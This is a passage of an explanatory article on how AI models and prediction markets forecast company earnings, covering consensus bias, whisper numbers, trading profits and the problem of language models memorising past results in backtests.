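Roberts compared Samaya's forecasts with the plain consensus, so we can check the 40 wins in 50 against the shifted consensus. If 84% of companies beat on EPS and 75% beat on revenue, a tiny upward shift should win about 42 times in 50 when every forecast is for EPS, 37 or 38 times when every one is for revenue, and about 40 times for an even mix. Roberts doesn't give the mix, and Fortune's 50 companies are not a random sample of the index, so this estimate could easily be off by a few wins. Even so, 40 wins is roughly what the shifted consensus would achieve, though it would be very unlikely from coin tosses.

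The results are more mixed at the five companies with published figures. Adding 1% to each consensus beats the plain consensus at UPS, Palantir, Permian Resources and Yum Brands, but loses at Verizon, where revenue fell short. Samaya also won at four of the five, losing at Yum instead of Verizon. With Amazon and Google included, which both missed on revenue, the 1% rule and Samaya each win at four of seven.

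The accuracy scores separate the two forecasters much more clearly. On the five published companies, the consensus plus 1% misses the result by an average of 4.2%, barely better than the consensus at 4.8%. Samaya's average was 2.2%. Its adjustments were also nothing like a fixed shift:

| Company | Samaya's adjustment to the consensus | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| UPS | +1.9% | +3.1% |
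| Palantir | +5.5% | +6.0% |
| Permian Resources | +10.4% | +10.4% |
| Yum Brands | −4.7% | +4.7% |

Except at Yum, the adjustments rise with the surprises. A 5% shift would have reduced the average miss to 2.9%, not far behind Samaya's, but nobody could have known to pick 5% without seeing the results.

The other 45 of Samaya's 50 forecasts would settle most of this, because anyone with the company names could look up the results and the consensus.

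The first thing to check would be how Samaya did at companies that missed the consensus. Suppose 40 of the 50 companies beat it and 10 missed. Samaya could have earned Fortune's headline by winning at all 40 companies that beat and none that missed, which is what the shifted consensus would produce. It could also have earned it by winning at 33 that beat and 7 that missed. That would be strong evidence of skill, because winning at a company that misses requires a forecast below the analysts' figure, and it is hard to choose the right companies for that when most of them beat. Verizon and Yum rule out the pure version of the first case, but Samaya's results could still be close to it, with about 35 small upward adjustments and a few forecasts that took real judgment.

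The list would also allow a comparison of Samaya with the shifted consensus at each company, using a shift fixed from earlier quarters. With a 1% shift, Samaya beats the shifted consensus at four of the five published companies. If it did so at a similar rate across all 50, the low-bar argument would be much weaker. If it won at only about half, it would have done no better than a simple adjustment to the consensus.

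### Whether correcting a known bias counts as forecasting

Samaya's defenders reasonably reply that investors want accurate numbers and don't care why the old ones were wrong. If the consensus is too low for well-known reasons, a forecaster should correct it. It is accepted practice for weather forecasters to correct models that run too cold.

A hedge fund can add 1% to every consensus estimate without a language model. Professional investors have known since at least 1997 that the consensus tends to be low, and they may already allow for this in the whisper number or the share price. Only the accuracy that Samaya adds beyond such a uniform adjustment would be worth paying for.

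However, a forecaster can usefully improve on a uniform shift without real foresight. Companies differ in how cautiously they guide, so a forecaster could add a different amount for each one, based on its history. A single past surprise is an unreliable basis for that adjustment. UPS beat the consensus by 43 cents in the third quarter of 2025. Adding the same 43 cents to Bloomberg's consensus of $1.62 a year later would have given a forecast of $2.05 against a result of $1.67, an error more than seven times as large as the analysts' own. A long average also goes out of date when a company's business changes, as UPS's did when it gave up Amazon's parcels. To judge whether this quarter's guidance is as cautious as the last ten, a forecaster has to read what the managers said and know what has happened since. A language model could plausibly do that better than a formula. This would still be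 bias correction, but it should count as skill.

The correction may also stop working if enough people adopt it. Roberts expects that companies may soon have to beat targets that nobody has deliberately lowered, but that seems optimistic, at least for the published consensus. S&P Global's rule against computer-generated forecasts would exclude AI forecasts from the consensus, and analysts would still have the same reasons to keep it low. Companies would probably go on beating it in the headlines, while investors with better forecasts judged them against those forecasts instead.

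## What investors really expect: whisper numbers, buy-side forecasts and prices

Investors pay more for a company they expect to earn more, so the share price already reflects their expectations. When results come out, the price should move only if they differ from what investors expected. If investors know that analysts usually aim low, they will expect more than the analysts' consensus forecast, so a company can beat it and still disappoint them.

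Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share every quarter, but investors expect $1.08 and value the company at 20 times a year's earnings. Its shares cost 4 × $1.08 × 20 = $86.40. The company then reports $1.04, beating the consensus by 4 cents. If investors now expect $1.04 every quarter, the shares fall 3.7% to $83.20. If investors had believed the consensus, the shares would have cost $80, and the same report would have raised them by 4%.

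Something like this may have happened to the chipmaker Nvidia. On November 17, 2026, it reported adjusted EPS of $2.68 against an estimate of $2.47, and revenue of $115.8 billion against $108.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). Nvidia had now beaten both estimates six quarters in a row, so investors had good reason to expect another beat. The shares fell sharply, according to *Nvidia stürzt trotz außergewöhnlicher Quartalszahlen ab* ("Nvidia plunges despite exceptional quarterly figures", 2026). But Nvidia also forecast a lower gross margin and had an interim chief executive and an open board investigation, any of which could have hurt the shares.

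Shares also rise after about 40% of misses, according to McKinsey's *What a new investor survey reveals about consensus estimates* (2026). When a company keeps beating the consensus, 49% of investors in the survey treat this as a sign of good performance, and 22% conclude that its guidance is conservative.

A model that beats the consensus may therefore be less accurate than the forecast investors use. Nobody publishes that forecast, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

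### Whisper numbers

Whisper numbers began to circulate among traders in about 1994. Bagnoli et al. (1999), in *Whisper forecasts of quarterly earnings per share*, compared them with analysts' forecasts from First Call, a data firm. They collected 943 whispers about 127 companies, many in technology, from January 1995 to May 1997, mostly from websites and online message boards, according to Purdue News' *Study* (1998). The whispers were higher than the analysts' forecasts and closer to what the market expected. Trading on the gap between whispers and analysts' forecasts earned returns beyond what the market's movements would explain.

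Timing may explain part of this. Analysts often published in the first week of a quarter and seldom revised their forecasts, while whispers appeared a week or two before the quarter ended. It was also unclear where whispers came from. Stan Levine, First Call's director of quantitative research, told Purdue News that whispers could turn up "on the Internet or on the bathroom wall", and worried that people could spread false ones.

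By the end of the decade, a website called WhisperNumber.com was systematically collecting whisper numbers. Its software searched thousands of message-board posts a day, visitors could add their own figures, and staff removed absurd values and obvious duplicates before averaging the rest. About 95% of the figures came from individual investors, so a published whisper mostly reflected their views, not those of hedge funds.

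Zaima and Harjoto (2007), in *Do Bulls and Bears Listen to Whispers?*, used the site's data for 136 companies from January 1999 to April 2002. In the rising market up to March 2000, the median company earned exactly what the whisper had forecast, but beat the analysts' forecast by 4% of its EPS. But the whispers' errors were more spread out. The middle 80% ranged from 25% too high to 22% too low, compared with 3% too high to 25% too low for analysts. The whispers were less biased than the analysts' forecasts, but not clearly more accurate. Zaima and Harjoto also warn that the site's own processing may have forced the median error to zero.

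Later tests were less favorable to whispers. *Does the Market Listen to Whispers* (Bhattacharya, Sheikh and Thiagarajan, 2006) found that whispers up to March 2001 were more optimistic than the consensus and no more accurate. *Whisper forecasts of earnings per share* (Brown and Fernando, 2011) extended the original study beyond its small group of technology companies and found that analysts were more accurate. The advantage Bagnoli et al. found may therefore have been specific to young technology companies in the 1990s.

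### Buy-side forecasts

Funds keep their analysts' forecasts private, so there is little evidence on how good they are. One of the ten largest buy-side firms in the US gave researchers access to its reports. *Buy-Side vs. Sell-Side Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts* (Groysberg, Healy and Chapman, 2008) found that the firm's forecasts from 1997 to 2004 were more optimistic and less accurate than those of sell-side analysts. *Sell-side analysts more accurate than buy-side* (Noble, 2008) reports that, for a company with EPS of $2, the average buy-side error was 21 cents larger than the sell-side error for forecasts up to three months ahead and 30 cents larger for those more than 18 months ahead.

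The firm had 20 to 30 analysts, compared with an average of more than 186 at the sell-side firms, and its typical report was two pages long. It also kept more of its weak forecasters and did not measure its analysts against sell-side analysts, whose pay depends partly on such rankings. Paul Gardner, a portfolio manager at a small Canadian firm, told Noble that he might spend 20 minutes a year on a company like Telus.

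The firm's funds still had better average Morningstar ratings than the funds of other top-ten firms over one, three and five years, so good investing evidently didn't require the best EPS forecasts. The data cover only one firm and are more than 20 years old, but they count against the idea that professional investors privately hold much better forecasts than the published consensus. Investors may simply take the consensus and add the amount by which they expect the company to beat it.

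### Crowdsourced and weighted forecasts

Estimize is an open website where anyone can enter an earnings forecast. *The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts* covers 51,012 Estimize forecasts by more than 3,000 contributors. Combining them with analysts' forecasts from the I/B/E/S database improved accuracy at every horizon, even after the researchers allowed for differences in timing and bias. Early work on whisper numbers may not have fully allowed for these differences. The result does not show that the crowd alone was more accurate than analysts.

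Estimize also seems to have changed analysts' behavior. *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?* (Jame, Markov and Wolfe, 2017) compared companies that joined the platform with similar companies that did not. Analysts' short-term forecasts became less biased and more accurate for the companies that joined, especially those that few analysts had covered or that had good Estimize forecasts. Longer-term forecasts were as biased as before. This somewhat supports Roberts's expectation that AI forecasts will make targets harder to lower, although most large companies still beat the consensus.

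LSEG's SmartEstimate, by contrast, reweights the forecasts of professional analysts. Suppose three analysts forecast $1.06, $1.00 and $0.94, for a consensus of $1.00, and the first has the best record and the newest forecast. If that forecast counts three times, the weighted average is

(3 × 1.06 + 1.00 + 0.94) ÷ 5 = $1.024

This SmartEstimate is 2.4% above the consensus, and LSEG would report the difference as a positive "Predicted Surprise". Dhillon adds that the shares can move as the consensus moves toward the SmartEstimate, so an investor who waits for the results may be too late.

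Independent research supports giving more weight to analysts who have been more accurate. In *Lured by the Consensus*, Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017) divided analysts into high- and low-quality groups by their past accuracy and got a more accurate forecast than the consensus. They also found that investors gave the consensus too much weight and neglected what the better analysts wrote. But weighting, like plain averaging, can't remove a bias that all the analysts share.

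### Prediction markets

Polymarket, a website where people bet cryptocurrency on future events, introduced contracts on company earnings in September 2025. A contract pays $1 if the company's earnings per share exceed the analysts' consensus and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 70 cents, bettors think the company has roughly a 70% chance of beating the consensus.

A year later, *Polymarket Bettors Called Earnings Right 78.5% of the Time* (FitzGerald, 2026) reported that analysts had been right only 43.7% of the time. FitzGerald relied on Larry Swedroe's magazine summary of *Beating the Earnings Game*, an April 2026 paper by Daniel Rabetti, Jiaqi Shao and Che Zhang. According to *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?* (LeCompte, 2026), *Beating the Earnings Game* covers 469 contracts from September 2025 to February 2026, each based on the consensus on the day the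 contract opened.

The bettors' 78.5% accuracy was only slightly better than always predicting a beat, which would have been right 75.9% of the time in the same sample (FitzGerald, 2026, *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time*). The difference is 2.6 points, or about 12 of 469 contracts.

The analysts' 43.7% is harder to interpret, because a consensus forecast can't imply a result higher than itself. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using revisions to analysts' forecasts. Polymarket fixes the target when it opens a contract, on average about eight days before the results. The paper counts a later increase in analysts' forecasts as a prediction that the company will beat the target, and a cut as a prediction of a miss. These revisions were right 62% of the time, and the market's prediction on the day before the results was right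 77% of the time.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate how well each did on beats and misses separately, though only approximately because the percentages are rounded.

| | Market, 7 days before | Market, 1 day before | Analysts' revisions | Always "beat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 68% | 77% | 62% | 74% |
| Share of beats predicted | 85% | 90% | 62% | 100% |
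| Share of misses predicted | 15% | 42% | 62% | 0% |
| Average of the two shares | 50% | 66% | 62% | 50% |

A week before the results, the market did worse than always answering "beat", and with beats and misses weighted equally it did no better than a coin toss. By the last day it had real skill, but analysts' revisions caught a larger share of the misses and scored only about four points lower on the equal-weighted measure. The two columns also cover different sets of companies. The day before the results, 294 contracts had market prices but only 171 had analyst revisions, apparently because forecasts for the others didn't change.

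The missing contracts may explain why the two papers give analysts such different scores. If the 123 contracts without a revision had counted as predicted misses, the analysts' accuracy would have fallen from 62% to about 47%, close to the 43.7% in the other paper. That paper may have used a different method, but any rule that counts a missing revision as a predicted miss is likely to give a bad score to an analyst who published a good forecast early and didn't revise it.

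Other data suggest that Polymarket bettors can identify companies that are more likely to miss, which a rule that always predicts a beat cannot do. When they bet on a miss, the company misses 44% of the time, compared with 18% historically, according to figures from the broker Wolfe Research reported in JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*. When they are very confident of a beat, the company beats 90% of the time, compared with 81%.

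Wolfe's head of quantitative research, Yin Luo, thinks prediction markets' accuracy may come from the variety of people betting. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, attributes it to an informed minority. FitzGerald lists current and former employees among the participants. If their knowledge contributes to that accuracy, the odds contain information that a model reading public documents can't get.

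The odds also move quickly. On October 2, 2025, Tesla reported more vehicle deliveries than analysts had expected, and the price of its contract rose from 44 to 80 cents in under an hour. Analysts raised their forecasts afterwards. Tesla's earnings then fell short of forecasts, so the price had moved in the wrong direction.

Anyone can see these odds, but the market is small. The average contract had about $23,000 of trading, and its price changed in only 6% of the minutes it was open. Barron's notes in *Prediction Markets Face a New Test This Earnings Season* that odds on thinly traded contracts are more prone to large swings. It cites WD-40, the lubricant maker, which Polymarket gave an 88% chance of beating the $1.45 consensus. The company reported $1.28, and its shares fell 6.6%.

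Odds of a beat can't be compared directly with a model's EPS forecast, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues convert the odds into an EPS forecast. They assume that earnings surprises have the same distribution at every company, then shift that distribution up or down until the chance of a beat matches the contract's price. They take the middle of the shifted distribution as the market's EPS forecast. These forecasts were more accurate and much less biased than the analysts', though the data cover only two months.

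| Baseline | How it is collected | Main bias | Forecasting record | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper number | Message boards and website visitors | Often too high | Good for 1990s technology companies, no better than analysts later | Yes, but the source is often unknown |
| Buy-side forecast | Funds' own analysts | Too high at the one firm studied | Worse than the sell side there | No |
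| Estimize | Anyone who signs up | Varies with who contributes | Improves accuracy when added to analysts' forecasts | Yes |
| SmartEstimate | Analysts' forecasts, weighted by record and date | Any bias the best analysts share | Similar weighting beat the plain consensus | Mainly LSEG's clients |
| Prediction-market odds | Bets on beating a fixed consensus | Slightly too low, possibly by chance | Beats analysts' revisions, but only just beats always saying "beat" | Yes |

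### Testing which baseline investors use

Share prices offer a way to choose between the baselines. If a baseline matches what investors expected, the surprise measured against it should explain the share's movement when the results come out. If the baseline is wrong, part of the measured surprise is old news and the link will be weaker. Researchers test this with a regression, which fits a straight line through the data:

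return = a + b × surprise + unexplained part

The return is the share's gain or loss at the announcement. The R² of the regression is the fraction of the variation in returns that the surprise explains, so the baseline with the higher R² is probably closer to investors' expectations. Researchers then put two surprises in together:

return = a + b₁ × (surprise against the consensus) + b₂ × (surprise against the alternative) + unexplained part

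If b₁ falls to about zero while b₂ stays clearly positive, the alternative contains all the relevant information in the consensus. If both stay positive, each has relevant information that the other lacks.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues ran this regression for 294 announcements. The R² was 0.036 using the surprise against the consensus and 0.040 using the surprise against the Polymarket odds. With both surprises included, it was 0.058, and both remained statistically significant. Investors' expectations therefore seem to reflect both the consensus and the Polymarket odds, but the two surprises together leave 94% of the variation unexplained. Much of the rest probably reflects guidance and other news released with the results.

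The size of the effect is plausible. The share price moved by about 0.05% for each percentage point by which the outcome differed from the odds. WD-40 missed when the odds of a beat were 88%. The regression, with its constant term, implies a fall of about 5% for such a miss, and the shares actually fell 6.6%.

Studies applying the same test to whispers have reached conflicting results. Zaima and Harjoto found that returns were significantly related to the surprise against the whisper but not to the surprise against the analysts' forecast. But their regressions cover the two days before and the two days after the announcement, not the day itself, and explain at most 3% of the variation in returns. In the rising market, companies that fell short of the whisper lost 2.9% relative to the market over the three days after the announcement, while those that fell short of the analysts' forecast lost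 0.9%, which could be chance. In the falling market that followed, companies that missed the analysts' forecast lost more (3.1%) than those that missed the whisper (2.0%). Bhattacharya and colleagues found that whispers explained nothing about prices beyond what the consensus did. Brown and Fernando found that whispers did contain extra information, but that prices already fully reflected it. The Estimize consensus matched the market's expectation more closely than the I/B/E/S consensus did in the study of Estimize's first 51,012 forecasts.

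The regression identifies what investors believed, which may differ from the best available forecast. Michaely and colleagues find that investors rely too much on the consensus, so a more accurate forecast can match the market's expectation less closely. A model could therefore fail this test and still be valuable, because its forecasts would contain information that investors had missed.

The same regression could be run on Samaya's forecasts, but 50 companies are too few. Even with 294 announcements, R² differed by only 0.004 between the consensus and the Polymarket odds.

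### Whether accurate forecasts make money

Trading profits are the hardest test because a forecast earns investors nothing if the share price already reflects it. An investor who bought Palantir shares because of Samaya's near-perfect revenue forecast would have gained only briefly before AI shares fell.

On Polymarket, where a winning contract pays $1, a bettor who buys only contracts priced at 95 cents and is right 95% of the time makes no money. One who buys at 60 cents and is right 65% of the time makes an average of 5 cents per contract, or about 8%. Joshua Della Vedova's study of prediction markets found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually traded after the price had absorbed the information, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*. Traders made money by entering early and placing orders patiently.

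Traders who knew that analysts aim low might still have made money. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that contracts betting on a company to beat forecasts cost about 70 cents on average, and companies beat about three percentage points more often than that price implied. Buying every contract would have returned roughly 4% in eight days. They caution that the gap could be chance, and that so little trading takes place that even a high percentage return would not produce a large profit.

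In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, trading on GPT-4's predictions earned the extra 12% a year and had a higher Sharpe ratio than strategies based on other models. The Sharpe ratio is the return above a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. If the figures hold and don't come from the model's memory, GPT-4's predictions contained information that share prices lacked.

Trading costs can greatly reduce returns like these. Suppose an investor holds $1 million of shares and bets against another $1 million. Replacing every position on both sides takes $4 million of trades. If each trade costs 0.5% of its value, one replacement a year costs $20,000, or 2% of the $1 million. Replacing everything each quarter would cost 8% a year, or two thirds of a 12% advantage. Annual forecasts like GPT-4's are much cheaper to trade on than quarterly ones like Samaya's.

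Older machine-learning forecasts have also produced apparent profits. Jules van Binsbergen, whose study *Man vs. Machine Learning* found analysts too optimistic on average, told the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton that markets "seem to be buying the analysts' forecasts". If so, share prices contain the analysts' bias, and a forecaster who corrects it can profit. This fits Michaely and colleagues' results better than it fits the idea that investors see through the consensus. Investors could still see through the consensus just before an earnings announcement but trust it for next year, since they can easily learn that companies tend to beat it on the day but have few chances to check a longer-term forecast.

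Recent tests of language models as traders are less encouraging. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes how Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University had ten models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 10, 2026. They removed information that could identify the companies and corrected for overlap with the models' training data. Five of the ten models beat the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3% against 36.9% for the index, while a Kimi model lost 24.2%.

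The researchers then split each portfolio's return into the part that came from choosing good shares, known as alpha, and the part that came from general features of the portfolio, such as holding more small or fast-growing companies. Total alpha was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which even modest trading costs would cancel out, and negative for the other nine models. Qwen's large gain therefore came from the kinds of shares it held, which an investor could have bought without a model.

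This suggests that a language model's reading of public information is hard to turn into profit, at least for models of early 2026. It doesn't refute Samaya's accuracy, because picking shares in China is a much broader task than forecasting next quarter's EPS. Competition may make profiting harder still. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of investors said they often or consistently used generative AI tools when researching companies, and 81% at least occasionally. If many of them give similar models the same filings, share prices will reflect much of what those models find before companies report.

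## Whether a good historical record shows skill or memory

The simulated profits that Kim and colleagues reported, and the 60% accuracy behind them, come from years that GPT-4's training data covered. A model trained in 2026 and asked to "forecast" a company's 2022 earnings may have read the press release, the newspaper stories about it and the 2023 annual report, which repeats the 2022 figures for comparison. A correct forecast may therefore come from analysis or from memory.

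Look-ahead bias is much older than language models. Someone testing a trading rule on old data can easily include a figure that wasn't published until a month later, but they can also find it and delete it. A language model stores what it has read across billions of numerical settings, and nobody knows how to remove one quarter's data from them. *Fin-RSI* (2026) cites a survey of 164 papers, only about a quarter of which acknowledged look-ahead bias.

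### How much models recall

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, for old figures, giving the name and date of each. They also showed it one day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal and asked for their date.

| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Daily close of the S&P 500, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
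| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Headlines, correct year | 98% | 29% |
| Headlines, correct month and year | 90% | 21% |

GPT-4o recalled large companies' share prices more accurately than small companies'. For month-end prices in the ten years before the cutoff, its average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked several models 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of US-listed companies, counting an answer as right if it was within 10%. Meta's Llama-3-70B gave the right 2017 revenue for 54% of companies, but the right 1995 revenue for only 6%. A company ten times as large had about 2.7 times the odds of a right answer. Models are therefore most likely to remember the recent results of the biggest companies, which are what earnings benchmarks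 usually test.

Remembering a company's revenue to within 10% would not help a model beat the analyst consensus, which was only 1.3% off for Verizon. But a rough memory can be enough if the test is only whether profit will rise or fall. A model that vaguely remembers 2020 as a terrible year for airlines can "predict" that an airline's profit will fall that year without looking at the accounts.

Recall can also affect tasks that seem to require only reading. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) had models use companies' earnings calls to identify the risks they faced. For some calls held before the pandemic, the models listed Covid-19.

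### Why the answers alone can't settle it

Testing a language model's forecasts for, say, January 2022 properly would require a version whose training stopped then. That version doesn't exist, so researchers tell the fully trained model to ignore everything later. If it correctly answers that earnings will rise, it may have reasoned well or remembered the result. A wrong answer that they will fall may be a forecasting error, or the model may be imitating what a forecaster of the time would have written. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that any answer is compatible with any forecast the earlier version might have made, so the answers alone can't show how skilled that version would have been.

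To test whether such an instruction works, researchers also told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. The instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions for a model. When the user's message repeated it, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. The refusals look more like compliance, but the model still contained the later figures, and a refusal doesn't show what it would have forecast without them.

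Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found signs of a subtler version of the problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. When they asked the model for past economic growth, its estimate for one quarter seemed to draw on the figures for the next, even when they told it to ignore the future.

The proof covers only what a tester can deduce from the model's answers. A tester can also use other evidence, such as how well a forecaster with no memory of the outcomes does on the same questions. This evidence can make skill a much more likely explanation than memory, or the reverse, without proving it.

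### Hiding the company and the date

A model can sometimes identify a company and date even after names and dates have been removed from a document to stop it from recalling the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls from 2006 to 2023, replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders, and asked GPT-4o which company was speaking, and when. It named the company, quarter and year from a statement by the furniture maker Ethan Allen that had been reduced to phrases like "Our adjusted EPS of number_e increased number_f percent".

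| Companies | Company correct | Year correct | Quarter and year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Largest third | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Smallest third | 31% | 33% | 6% |

Masking clearly failed to hide the company but was better at hiding the quarter, and a model needs to know both to recall a particular quarter's EPS. Apple is the exception. For a forecast of annual earnings, knowing the company and the year would be enough, and GPT-4o often identified both.

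A model can sometimes score well using little more than a company's name. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) studies cases where a company later has to correct its published accounts. The model recognised companies in masked transcripts, and it scored nearly as well with only a company's name as with the full transcript. High accuracy in that test was therefore weak evidence that the model could interpret what was said on a call.

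Masking also removes information that a forecaster legitimately needs. A reader who knows that UPS is giving up Amazon's parcels will interpret its falling revenue differently from one who knows only that "company_x" is losing "customer_y". But recognising the company does not always help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which a model made better forecasts from anonymous headlines than from the originals, even for years in its training data, apparently because its general knowledge of the company interfered.

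### GPT-4 and the anonymous accounts

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was relying on memory. They asked it to guess the company and the year from accounts they had stripped of names and dates, and it almost never could. They also ran it on a year whose outcomes came after its training cutoff, and it was nearly as accurate as on earlier years.

Neither test is conclusive by the standard of Lopez-Lira and colleagues. A failed guess shows only that one question did not draw out the memory. A full set of accounts is also almost enough to identify a company, since no two companies are likely to have reported the same figures. The later year is better evidence, but it is a single year, in which every company faced the same economy.

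The neural network that matched GPT-4's accuracy is harder to dismiss as evidence of skill, because it was trained only on earlier years and could not have memorized the outcomes. If GPT-4 had relied mainly on memory, it would be quite a coincidence for its accuracy to match the network's. The sample also goes back to 1968, and models retain little information about the finances of most companies from that long ago.

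Levy (2024) is much more sceptical, arguing in *Caution Ahead* that much of the superior performance of AI models on accounting and finance tasks comes from artifacts of the models rather than economic understanding. The paper focuses on look-ahead bias and poor numerical reasoning. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues' summary of the experiments, GPT-4o did badly on numerical tasks, and its predictions became no better than chance when Levy altered the figures in financial statements.

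Suppose a company's operating margin fell from 12% to 9%. Raising every figure in its accounts by 1% would leave those margins unchanged, so an analyst who works from ratios would make the same forecast, while a model that recognises the exact figures could do worse. But changes large enough to distort the margins would make the analyst's forecasts worse too, so a drop in GPT-4o's accuracy could mean either that it had relied on recall or that the accounts had become less informative. Running the neural network on the same altered accounts would help distinguish these explanations: if its accuracy held while GPT-4o's fell sharply, GPT-4o had probably relied on recall.

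Lopez-Lira and colleagues are right that the 60% figure can't be used to measure GPT-4's skill, but Kim and colleagues are probably right that memory did not produce most of it. Levy's result mainly weakens their explanation that GPT-4 reasons from ratios as an analyst would, because a model that struggles with numbers is unlikely to do that. The failed replication is also evidence against that explanation, though it used different companies and years.

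Newer models allow a cleaner check. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so its training data could have included the results that companies published between May and October 2025, but almost none of those from July to October 2026. Li and colleagues tested it on both periods. In the later period, its average error was still a third smaller than that of the rule that repeats last year's EPS, and memory can hardly explain this difference.

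Sol may still have memorized some of the 2025 results. Its errors were 26% smaller than Qwen2.5-72B's in 2025 but only 17% smaller in 2026. Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024 and could not have been trained on either set of results, so memorization would make Sol's lead larger in 2025 than in 2026. However, the later quarters were also harder to predict, which alone could have narrowed the gap.

*What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) shows that a model's lead can shrink after its training cutoff for reasons other than lost memory. Two recent models ranked healthcare shares by their prospects, and their twelve-month lead over older models shrank by 0.022 and 0.031 on a correlation scale once their cutoffs had passed. Over the same dates, the gap between two old models that could not have known any of the outcomes shrank by more, 0.070 and 0.042. Something in the market had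 changed, and the researchers concluded that their data could not identify a leak of outcomes into the recent models' training.

### A test based on how readily a model recalls

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures the recall of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B for each company and date, then checks whether the model forecasts better where its recall is stronger. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is December 2023.

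They first give the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. It must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can read off the probability of each answer:

recall score = P(up) + P(down)

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. When asked about July 29 without any mention of the loan, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999, so the recall score is almost 1. For a day the model has no information about, it should assign nearly all the probability to "unknown", which would put the score near 0.

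They then ask for the forecast in the ordinary way, with the news included, and run a regression:

outcome = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall score + b₃ × (forecast × recall score) + unexplained part

b₁ is how much the forecast tells us about the outcome when the model recalls nothing. b₃ is how much more it tells us when recall is complete. If the model is reasoning from the news, its memory of the date should make no difference and b₃ should be about zero. A clearly positive b₃ suggests that remembered outcomes have leaked into the forecasts.

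The test covered two tasks. In one, the model read a headline and judged whether it was good, bad or neutral for the next day's share price. In the other, it read an earnings call and predicted the company's capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and machines) two quarters later.

| | News headlines | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Period | 2012 to 2023 | 2006 to 2020 |
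| Effect of the forecast, ignoring recall | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| b₁, effect with no recall | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| b₃, extra effect with full recall | 0.162 | 0.512 |

When the model rated a headline "good" rather than "neutral", the next-day return was 0.14 percentage points higher if the model recalled nothing and 0.30 points higher if its recall was complete. Ignoring recall would have given an estimate of 0.21 points, so about a third of the apparent skill may have come from the model already knowing the answer.

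For earnings calls, b₃ is nearly as large as b₁ but matters much less, because the model recalled very little about capital expenditure. In the conference slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report that the average recall score for earnings calls did not exceed 0.05 in any year. Allowing for recall lowers the forecast's effect only from 0.547 to 0.534, or about 2%. Recall can therefore badly contaminate a historical test on one task and barely affect it on another. Quarterly EPS gets far more press coverage than capital expenditure, so its recall scores would probably be higher.

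The yearly scores also show that the model's memory stopped before its stated cutoff, the end of 2023. The average for headlines fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites research that likewise found effective cutoffs months before the dates vendors report. A test that starts after the stated cutoff therefore has some margin for safety. After the cutoff, b₃ was no longer statistically significant for either task.

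Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gives a case that the test would miss. Suppose the model remembers half the outcomes perfectly and makes unbiased forecasts of the other half. When it forecasts 5%, the outcome is exactly 5% in the remembered half and 5% on average in the other. The line through the data has the same slope in both halves, so b₃ is zero and the model passes, although it recalled half of its answers.

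The test can also wrongly indicate memory. Models remember dramatic events at large companies best, and good news may move prices more on such days, which would make b₃ positive even for a model that wasn't relying on memory. Jingyu He suggests repeating the recall question with the wrong date or the wrong company. If the wrong-date score gives the same result, the test is detecting the company's fame rather than the model's memory of the event.

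Recall scores also need a suitable baseline, because a model that knows nothing about an outcome does not guess at random. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) makes this point about economic data, and therefore compares each model with others that cannot know the outcome. In an earnings test, a model that had never seen a quarter's results but always answered "beat" would be right about 78% of the time, and would seem to have an excellent memory.

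### Models that have never read the future

The most thorough way to rule out memory is to train a model only on text from before the test period. Testing every year from 2015 to 2025 this way requires a separate model for each year. These models are expensive to train, and they are small. According to the slides by Gao and colleagues, they have 1.3 to 4 billion parameters, while the smallest of the models that mostly lost to the median analyst in the 10-Q study had 7 billion.

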